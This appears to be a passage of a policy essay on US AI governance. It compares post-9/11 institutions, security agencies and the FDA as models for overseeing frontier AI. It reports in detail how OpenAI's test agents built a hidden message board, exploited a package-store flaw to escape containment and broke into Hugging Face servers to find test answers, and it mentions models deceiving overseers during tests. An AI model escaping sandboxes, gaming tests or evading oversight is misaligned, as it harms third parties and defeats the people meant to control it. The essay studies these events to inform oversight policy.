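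In Easterly's plan, the council addresses one account of what went wrong in 2001, that nobody assembled the warnings. The accountable official addresses another, that leaders received the warnings and did too little. Easterly seems to put growing weight on the second account. In a post for the RSA Conference, the cybersecurity organisation she now runs, she writes that the greatest risk may no longer be a failure of imagination but a failure to act on what people already know.

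### Who knew what before the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face case is well enough documented to test her diagnosis. OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It intended the models to work without internet access. One of the few services they could reach was Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

The behaviour began two months earlier, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* recounts from the company's technical report. On 8 May a model in training received a task that needed files it could not get, tried to fetch them through Artifactory, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. That month an internal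 team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network and decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July Artifactory failed. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, told the manufacturer about the flaw and restarted its evaluations on 7 July. Within a week the agents were running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, looking for the answers to the test.

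The decision of 27 June matters most, because stopping the run then would probably have prevented what followed. If the staff on call did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, this was a failure to share information, much like the CIA's failure to pass on the names of two hijackers. But they had correctly worked out what the agents were doing, so a failure of imagination looks more likely. The restart on 7 July also suggests this. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI later said it had at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and only afterwards understood that its models were resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A team that sees only a security problem will repair the leak it knows about, when it should also assume that agents searching for leaks will find another.

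The staff evidently also had the authority to stop the test, but no rule made stopping the default. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule, under which staff get an alert within 30 minutes and the work pauses automatically if nobody resolves the problem.

The clearest failure to share information came after the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's investigators to their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so each company had part of the explanation.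 By then the intrusion was over, and quicker sharing could not have protected Hugging Face, but it might have stopped the agents from gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July.

The government had no part in any of these decisions. OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities after it discovered the breach, a spokesperson said (Business Standard, *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident on 23 July.

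Easterly's council, meeting weekly, would have met at least once between the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. Somebody from another laboratory might have recognised the pattern, since Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. But companies would raise what they considered important, and OpenAI's staff had just decided that this alert was not important enough to stop a test. The meeting would have helped only if a rule had required OpenAI to report the alert.

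The federal review of new models would have missed it too. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release, but the model that did most of the damage was a research system that OpenAI never intended to release. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded within days that oversight has to reach the systems companies use internally as well as those they are about to sell (summarised in CSET's *Helen Toner*, 2026).

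### The parts of the 9/11 response, one by one

The response to 9/11 combined several functions that AI policy could adopt separately. The table shows what each would require, based on the questions of how much control an institution has and whose consent it needs.

| Function | Form after 9/11 | What an AI version would need | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling warnings | Agencies exchanged names and reports | Alerts and near misses from inside companies | The companies, unless a law compels them |
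| Incident reporting | No close counterpart | A definition of a reportable event | Congress or state legislatures |
| Joint analysis centre | National Counterterrorism Center | Raw records, and analysts who understand them | Agencies and companies |
| Independent inquiry | 9/11 Commission | Power to demand company documents | Congress, or a state with subpoena power |
| One accountable official | Homeland security adviser, later the intelligence director | Power to order a test or a pause | The president, and Congress for new powers |
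| Merging agencies | Department of Homeland Security | Agencies whose AI work overlaps | Congress |

In 2001, government agencies held the warnings that needed pooling, and the president and Congress could order those agencies to cooperate. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about AI. In a November 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, found that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and that laboratories shared information with the government voluntarily, a situation it called "insufficient" (CNAS 2025). A company would face no penalty for staying away from Easterly's council.

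The council could also receive more material than it can review. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way its designers did not intend, occurs in all current frontier models. The company searched millions of past runs for behaviour like that of July. A weekly meeting could not cover every such case. Counterterrorism analysts also had too much material to review in the case of the Detroit bomber in 2009.

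#### Reporting, and the fear of punishment

A legal duty to report incidents would remove OpenAI's discretion over whether to disclose them. In this respect AI is easier to govern than terrorism, because al-Qaeda hid from the government, whereas OpenAI is a lawful firm that a legislature can order to report. The post-9/11 institutions could not impose such a duty on their main adversary, so civil aviation, where operators must report accidents, is a closer model.

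However, even lawful firms have legal reasons to keep quiet. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) argues that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet and led to a conviction under that law. One answer is that the law punishes intentional access, and Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test. Even so, the possibility of prosecution will make companies careful about what they disclose voluntarily.

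Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment see the same problem with sudden bans in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026). They argue that if a laboratory finds that its next model could help to make biological weapons, and nothing obliges it to tell anyone, its executives may hesitate to approach a government that has just shut down a competitor. In 2024 Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, proposed a remedy. Her office's report to President Biden recommended safe harbours, so that people could report vulnerabilities to the government without fear of prosecution, according to GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. Some careless companies would escape punishment, which seems acceptable for near misses but harder to justify when a third party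 such as Hugging Face has suffered a break-in.

Voluntary disclosure after the summer was slow. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity on their systems, some of them run by governments, and was still notifying more. It generally withheld the victims' names, which protects them but prevents outsiders from judging the scale.

Mandatory reporting has some chance of becoming law. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI oversight laws, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 elections, there were signs that incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protection could win supermajorities, though he calls this less certain than support for tighter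 export controls. Since President Trump opposes binding rules, supporters may need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

#### A joint analysis centre

Parts of an analysis centre already exist in separate agencies. The June order directs the National Security Agency and CISA to set classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of new models, and puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws (The Cipher Brief, *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with the companies' cooperation. The clearinghouse handles software flaws, not the behaviour of AI agents, so it is unclear whether the alert of 27 June would have belonged there. Paul (2026) says in *On 9/11’s 25th anniversary, modernizing government starts with remembering our past* that federal agencies still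 struggle to share information with each other, which suggests that dividing the work this way will cause trouble.

A centre would also help rule out AI as the cause of an incident. In November 2026 a series of failures grounded American flights and interrupted email and banking services. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department Congress created after 9/11, suggested on television that AI might be responsible, citing a technology industry contact he would not name. The transport secretary had already attributed the grounding to a router upgrade at a radio site in Arkansas. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses, And Washington Has No Plan* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and denied that AI was involved, and that JPMorgan Chase said it had no evidence of a cyber cause. This looks like the kind of false alarm that Easterly's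 examples leave out.

The Counterterrorism Center had a claim on other agencies' files and analysts. An AI centre would need records of what AI agents did during tests, which contain trade secrets, and people who can interpret them. In return, it could vouch for companies that are attacked and get them access to the best tools within hours, which would give companies a reason to call. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, safety filters on the proprietary models it tried blocked its requests, and it turned to a Chinese model instead.

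#### An independent inquiry

The independent inquiry is the part of the 9/11 response that best fits AI. The 9/11 Commission could subpoena documents, and it reviewed some 2.5 million pages and interviewed more than 1,200 people. This let it check officials' statements against their agencies' files.

The Hugging Face intrusion has had nothing comparable. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, to examine what happened, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted their review to 7 to 13 July. That covers the attack but not the warnings of May, the decision of 27 June or the failure of 4 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account for the most instructive part of the story. The company deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing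 facts, but it also retained its outside experts to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that companies often use to keep findings confidential.

State governments have come closest to compulsory access. Fifteen attorneys general demanded more details in August, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. But prosecutors look for violations of law, and a company under investigation will be careful about what it says. A commission like the 9/11 Commission has no power to punish and can ask why sensible people made a bad decision. Congress could create one for AI without deciding who should regulate the technology.

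#### One official, or one department

The United States has had something like Easterly's accountable official since October 2026, when Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new White House Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's duties include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Tom Ridge's experience after 9/11 suggests that such an official has only as much influence as the president's interest in the subject allows. When asked in September, Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. A better classified assessment does not help much if the president has already made up his mind.

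The official would also need suitable powers. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) concludes from the 18-day freeze on Anthropic's models in June that the government needs options between inaction and a ban. One such option would be an order to suspend one kind of test until outsiders have looked at it, which would have suited the situation at OpenAI on 27 June. As Easterly describes the post, her official could order extra government tests but could not suspend a company's own tests.

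Merging agencies is the part of the 9/11 response with the least to offer AI governance. Putting CAISI, CISA and the Treasury's clearinghouse into one department would not make companies share any more records, and it would not have alerted officials to the May message board any sooner. The best argument for a merger is that the government has few AI specialists and scatters them, much as three departments once stationed separate inspectors at the same border post. But lending staff to a joint centre would bring them together without years of disruption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Scaling Intelligence* doubts more generally that new regulators would solve the problem, on the grounds that security assumptions lapsed because nobody had the job of revisiting them. A new regulator could be given that job, so the objection applies more to careless design than to new regulators in general.

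### Who in government could read the warnings?

Every function of the 9/11 response that fits AI depends on officials who understand what an AI laboratory shows them. The FBI and the CIA had many faults in 2001, but they employed people who knew about al-Qaeda. The government knows much less about frontier AI than those agencies knew about al-Qaeda.

Callahan's central argument in Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) is that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise, starting now. Staff losses and vacancies at CISA, whose partnership with industry Easterly offers as her model, support Callahan's argument. According to WIRED's *Fears Mount That US Federal Cybersecurity Is Stagnating—or Worse*, the agency lost about 1,000 people, more than a third of its workforce, and its acting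 director told staff in November 2025 that about 40 per cent of posts in key areas were vacant.

People with quite different politics agree about the gap. The America First Policy Institute, which is conservative, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that CAISI has no basis in statute and lacks proper funding. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, started a rapid-response fellowship to relieve what its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* calls an urgent shortage. Horizon has an interest in reporting a shortage, but the institute has no obvious reason to exaggerate on Horizon's behalf.

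The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found that most of the critical expertise the government would need in a crisis is outside government (*Building AI Surge Capacity*, 2025). Agencies can legally bring in outside experts through routes such as temporary exchanges and consultant appointments, but LawAI concludes that hiring delays, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules make these routes too slow for an emergency. It recommends that agencies start by listing the specialists they already have.

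Some of those obstacles exist for good reason. Many of the people who could interpret an OpenAI incident work for OpenAI or a competitor, and may own shares in their employer. A council that relied on the companies for all its technical judgement would repeat the situation of 27 June on a larger scale, with the developer deciding how worried everyone should be. The government needs enough engineers to tell when a company is wrong and challenge it, though it needs fewer than the laboratories do.

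### Before the disaster or after it

Part of the case for Congress to act now is based on how a large attack might unfold. George Franco, a retired Special Forces officer, observes in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that American disaster relief relies on unaffected regions to send help. An AI-enabled cyberattack could strike many regions at once, leaving no spare capacity to send. He wants laws that strengthen civil defence, require backup systems and restrict the most dangerous tools to people who have passed background checks. John Cohen, a former head of intelligence at the Department of Homeland Security, thinks security and law enforcement officials must treat AI as their problem, because attack plans that once took a decade could now take hours (CBN News' *Former DHS Intelligence Chief Warns AI Could Shrink Attack Planning*). His figures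 are a practitioner's impression, not a measurement. Both men are thinking chiefly of enemies who use AI, and their measures would help less with a test that goes wrong inside an American company.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins give the strongest warning against acting in a panic, and events lend it some support. Easterly (2026) recounts in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* that Trump cancelled a first executive order on AI testing hours before the signing, out of concern for the industry, and then signed one with a shorter review period. Less than two weeks later, his administration banned access to Anthropic's Mythos model worldwide, then lifted the ban by the end of June. Some officials had meanwhile proposed licensing AI models like new drugs. A former CISA employee, writing for the University of Maryland, accepted that a response to Mythos was necessary but thought this kind of vetting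 was aimed at the wrong point. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect worse next time, because if civilian agencies cannot assess a threat, politicians will turn to the military and the intelligence services, which prefer secrecy and central control.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to, since both want the government to prepare before the next shock. They differ over whether it should first acquire new powers or the competence to use them. The events of June suggest that competence should come first, because the administration already had the power to take a model offline but seems to have lacked a settled way of judging when it should. Reporting duties are an exception, since officials need the information they provide to become competent. How easily a mistake can be undone also matters. The government reversed the Mythos ban within three weeks, but the department that Congress assembled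 in 2002 still exists despite calls to rebuild it.

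## What does a model built on security agencies leave out?

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. An office created in the reorganisation after 9/11 therefore now leads the government's work on AI. This is a security-led model, meaning one run by intelligence, defence or homeland-security bodies. Critics usually object that such bodies neglect the regulatory and economic problems that AI causes.

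### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Scott Kupor runs the federal Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

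Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter. The force leaves risk management mainly to the industry. It will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend better responses that need no new legal powers. Its work can continue beyond 120 days or pass to a government agency. One of its outside participants is Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser on 11 September 2001.

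The force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its report to the president is due 120 days after that meeting, around 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. Michael will design a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. The Department of Labor will handle effects on jobs and the economy, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

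Clayton also oversees a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The one-page accord commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

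The force's power to compel anyone is less clear. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the role would have, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

### Commerce or the intelligence agencies

Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies disputed which of them should lead on frontier models. Commerce had a good claim because CAISI, its centre for testing models, was already at work, and the department administers export controls. But when it used those controls against Anthropic's models in June, it appeared to lack suitable powers. Congressman Ted Lieu called it embarrassing that Commerce had to resort to an export law in response to the models' hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai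 kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

Security officials have since gained influence. The June executive order gave the National Security Agency a role in the classified process for measuring hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by August the Office of the National Cyber Director was preparing to show companies a draft of the framework for voluntary early access. None of the force's four leaders is a Commerce official.

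Whoever writes the tests also influences what the government pays attention to. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the classified process identifies the "covered frontier models" to which the early-access framework applies. Since the process measures hacking ability, a model that is poor at hacking but gives dangerous advice to teenagers could fall outside the framework.

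### Do security officials look only for enemies?

Intelligence agencies exist to find adversaries, so they probably see AI mainly as something adversaries might use. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that coming second in AI would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries". The Justice Department set up its own task force to work with his. The new task force's purpose, under the department's memo of 13 October, is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That purpose does not obviously cover a laboratory accident in which nobody broke the law.

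However, the Super Intelligence Force has already dealt with problems that involve no enemy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first case as an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The force's leaders responded by telling AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The science advisers' study will also cover "model control and accountability", as well as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

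A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. Trump told the force to keep the United States ahead in AI, and officials with that goal will see any pause as a setback. Kupor has argued that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He may be right about an industry-wide slowdown, but OpenAI's decision of 27 June concerned a single test, which the company could have suspended for a week without falling behind anyone. An official focused mainly on China may find it hard to treat the two cases differently.

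### Jobs, competition, consumers and discrimination

The force gives these four subjects very different amounts of attention.

Employment gets little attention. The Labor Department will receive reports, but it has nobody among the leaders. The legislative framework the administration proposed in March 2026 does include "building an AI-ready workforce" (the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)), but it is a request to Congress and gives no official the job of responding if graduates cannot find work. The administration has taken a similarly light approach to the electricity costs of data centres. In March, seven technology companies signed a non-binding pledge to cover those costs themselves.

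Antitrust officials are involved but have no evident task on competition. Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has a representative on that department's task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. But none of the six functions in the Justice memo mentions competition between AI companies. The accord might reduce competition. Its signatories pledged to meet regularly to agree on best practices, NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports. Shared safety standards may do a lot of good, but large companies can also agree on standards that a newcomer cannot afford to meet. Ferguson, who would normally help investigate such an arrangement, is now a vice chair of the body that oversees it.

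The critics' case is weakest on consumer protection. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots. The White House says the new law enforcement committee will also coordinate consumer protection. Kupor wants to rely on existing statutes, but legal experts caution that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*.

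A model built on security agencies gives discrimination the smallest place. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists civil liberties among the topics of the February report, but the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division is not among the offices that send representatives to the task force. An employer whose software rejects older applicants may still be breaking the law, and the victims can complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But many of them will never learn that software rejected them, so someone in government has to look for such cases.

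However, the force has not merged any agencies. The FTC and the Labor Department keep their own budgets and staff, so security work is less likely to crowd out their other duties than it was for the agencies merged into DHS.

### Secrecy and open technology

The government has not published its framework for testing models. Only the participating companies will know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, which often criticises the technology industry, objects that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Outside researchers cannot tell whether the tests measure the right abilities or how meaningful a pass is. Start-ups that are not participating also cannot prepare for the rules.

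Some secrecy is necessary, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models on the answers and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not withholding which models the government examined, what abilities it looked for, or whether it asked for changes before release. The 9/11 Commission worked with far more sensitive material and still published a detailed account. During its inquiry, the White House declassified most of the August 2001 briefing about bin Laden.

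Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that security services prefer central control, a concern that matters most for open models. Security agencies usually protect a dangerous technology by limiting who has it, through clearances and export controls. A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. Security officials have the stronger case when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. For most other models, restricting access also hurts people who want to use them for research or defence. Broad American restrictions would probably push more of these people towards Chinese models, as safety filters pushed Hugging Face towards them after its break-in.

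### Powers that outlast the emergency

Congress tried to limit some of the powers it granted after 9/11 by giving sixteen provisions of the PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. This forced Congress to vote on them again, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, did not lapse until 2020.

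The Super Intelligence Force is a poor example of this danger because it has received no new powers. Some Democrats have the opposite complaint. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Like Tom Ridge's White House office, it depends on the president's support, and a later president could dissolve it quickly.

The export-control order of June fits the warning better. The administration used a general power over trade to freeze a commercial product, and nothing prevents it from doing so again for a worse reason. A narrower law might restrain the government. The bill Lieu introduced in July would require companies to report incidents and would create a formal procedure for responding, with steps ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off. Officials would then have less excuse for improvising with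 export law, especially if Congress also specified who may take each step and how a company can appeal.

### Can security agencies supervise companies?

Licensing and supervising companies requires skill in writing rules that companies can follow, inspecting the companies regularly, and responding in proportion to the fault. Intelligence agencies do little of this. They collect information, mostly about foreigners, and the law that created the CIA denies it any police or subpoena powers.

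Clayton has plenty of relevant experience. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, from 2017 to 2020. It brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in those years, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He has cited the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a model for AI. But his successor as intelligence director may be a general or a career spy without regulatory experience, and the office has no staff of company inspectors to make up for that.

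The objection also doesn't hold for all security agencies. DHS includes the Coast Guard, which inspects commercial ships, and the Transportation Security Administration, which issues binding security orders to airlines and pipeline operators. From 2007, DHS also inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from, until Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. So a security department can learn to supervise private companies, at least where its concern is a physical attack, but judging whether a company has trained a model responsibly would be new to it.

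### The case for putting security first

Some of the work of governing AI requires security clearances. A tester needs to know a military network's weaknesses to find out whether a model could break into it, and an analyst needs intelligence reports to judge what a Chinese laboratory has achieved or stolen. This is a strong reason to involve the intelligence agencies in testing, but a weaker reason for the intelligence director to run AI policy, because a civilian agency can employ people with clearances. The Department of Energy, for example, is a civilian agency that oversees nuclear weapons laboratories.

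Security concerns also get governments to act when other concerns don't, as the quick passage of the PATRIOT Act showed. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the June directives on AI as a "more cautious, custodial stance" by an administration that had given technology companies a fairly free hand. Models with advanced hacking abilities prompted this change after years of complaints about bias and jobs had failed to. But alarm about security has not yet produced binding rules. Crowell & Moring observe that by the end of September the White House had apparently moved back towards self-policing, despite the summer's break-ins, and the force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws.

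The best argument for a model built on security agencies is that the gravest risks from AI are security risks. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and no court could compensate them, whereas a worker who loses a job can often find another with help. When the government has few people who understand frontier models, it makes sense to assign them to the worst dangers. But work on jobs and competition needs different people, such as labour economists and antitrust lawyers. They could not do the work of pathogen specialists, so assigning them to AI would take little away from security.

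Supporters can also fairly say that the force is not purely a security body, because Ferguson's agency deals with ordinary companies every day. Whether that is enough depends on what each agency can legally do.

### Six problems and who could act on them

The table compares six problems that AI causes or could cause with the main powers of four government bodies. The trade regulator is the FTC.

| Problem | Intelligence office | DHS | Trade regulator | Labour department |
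|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model finds serious software flaws | Classified tests; knowledge of foreign hackers | Warns operators and coordinates repairs | Can sue companies that protect customers' data badly | None |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Tracks states and groups that want one | Prepares for an attack | Can act if a company lied about its safeguards | None |
| An AI agent escapes a test | Can receive reports, but cannot order a halt | Can help the victim | Can investigate careless security afterwards | None |
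| Entry-level jobs disappear | None | None | None | Collects figures and funds training |
| A few companies dominate the market | None | None | Can challenge mergers and sue monopolists | None |
| A chatbot harms its users | None | None | Can demand records and sue | None |

Software flaws are the best-covered problem, and the danger is that agencies will duplicate each other's work. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the classified tests and the clearinghouse, and required the personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. In July the White House (2026) launched GOLD EAGLE, a programme through which government (including DHS) and industry coordinate their work on vulnerabilities.

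Several agencies are concerned with biological weapons, but none of the four can require a developer to test whether its model would help someone make one, or to withhold a model that would. CAISI can test for this ability if the company agrees, but the company still decides whether to release the model. The classified process in the June order covers hacking, and the science advisers' study of biosecurity will produce advice.

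The FTC clearly has responsibility for harmful chatbots, though it usually acts after people have been hurt, and companies need no approval before releasing a chatbot. The FTC shares responsibility for market concentration with the Justice Department. Antitrust law would help against a merger or an unfair contract. It would do much less if only a few companies could afford the computing power for a frontier model, because the law does not forbid a company to become large by outspending its rivals.

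No one is responsible for dealing with the disappearance of entry-level jobs. The Labor Department can measure the problem and pay for training, but it has no power over the cause. Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't have to give notice because it hasn't laid anyone off. The loss would appear first in employment statistics, and no official is charged with deciding how bad the figures must get before the government acts.

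Nobody in government has clear authority to stop a dangerous test either. This is a security gap, although critics of the security-led model tend to assume that its gaps are only economic. If Michael's reporting system works, officials may hear about the next escape within hours. The reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require companies to notify them. But neither the intelligence director nor DHS has a clear power to suspend a company's own experiment, and export law mainly governs who may receive a technology. Under the accord, the developer decides whether to stop a test, with advice from its own safety team and an auditor it hires.

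## What can AI governance take from civilian regulators?

Nobody in the American government has clear authority to order an AI company to stop a dangerous test, but civilian agencies have long had such power over other products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can forbid a drug trial or keep a medicine off the market, and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground every aircraft of one design. When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, senators and witnesses cited the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency, according to Mangu-Ward's *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (2024). Altman called the nuclear regulator "a great analogy". Since then lawmakers have borrowed more from finance, where private auditors do much of the checking.

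### Medicines: the maker has to prove safety

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The law had not required the company to test it. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety to the FDA before they sold a new drug, though a company could start selling if the agency did not object in time. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval and show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

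The FDA can refuse to approve a drug because the company's evidence is too weak, without having to prove that the drug is dangerous. This power kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative was already popular in Europe when an American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. She did not know that thalidomide harms embryos, which doctors in Germany and Australia established only in late 1961. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly because the company had given samples to doctors.

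A company must notify the FDA 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. The first phase usually tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 volunteers. The second tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and the third on 300 to 3,000, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 20,000 cases among 20 million users. Statisticians get this upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, by dividing three by the number of patients.

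The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An earlier trial had suggested a similar risk in 2000, but the FDA could not order a change to the label and spent many months negotiating one with Merck. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to require new warnings and further studies after a drug is approved.

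The FDA also makes the mistake of approving good drugs too slowly. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to count than those killed by a bad one, so reviewers have reason to be slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and review times roughly halved within the decade. The agency now depends on the industry for much of its drug-review budget.

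### What would a trial of an AI model test?

A drug trial tests a fixed product for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, so no trial could show that it is safe in general. A regulator could still require the developer to supply evidence about particular dangers, such as whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen or can break into a well-defended network. Weak evidence would count against release, as it did for thalidomide.

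Developers can also widen a model's release in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to more than 50 vetted operators of critical infrastructure instead of the public, according to Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, in The Washington Times (2026). No law required this. Staged release works less well when the developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can then withdraw the model as Merck withdrew Vioxx.

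A good test result is also less reassuring for a model than for a drug, because some users will spend weeks looking for a way around the model's safeguards. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced to require government evaluation of advanced AI calls this "scheming behavior", a term that covers deceiving the designers, hiding capabilities and subverting oversight.

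Developers also keep changing their models after release. The FDA has some experience with this because it has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can make without a new application. This is easier for software that reads heart scans than for a chatbot, because the agency can check each new version of the scan software against one narrow task.

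Most proposals for regulating AI copy the FDA's requirement that drugs be approved before sale. The FDA's power to halt trials may be more useful to copy, because the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July was never meant for sale. Under a comparable rule, OpenAI would have had to file its plan for testing hacking ability, including how it would keep the agents off the internet. A regulator could then have halted the work when the May reports showed that the agents had reached the internet. The regulator would need engineers who can review such a plan in days. Trials that last years, as they do for drugs, would be unworkable for models that developers replace within months.

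### Aviation: separate the investigator from the regulator

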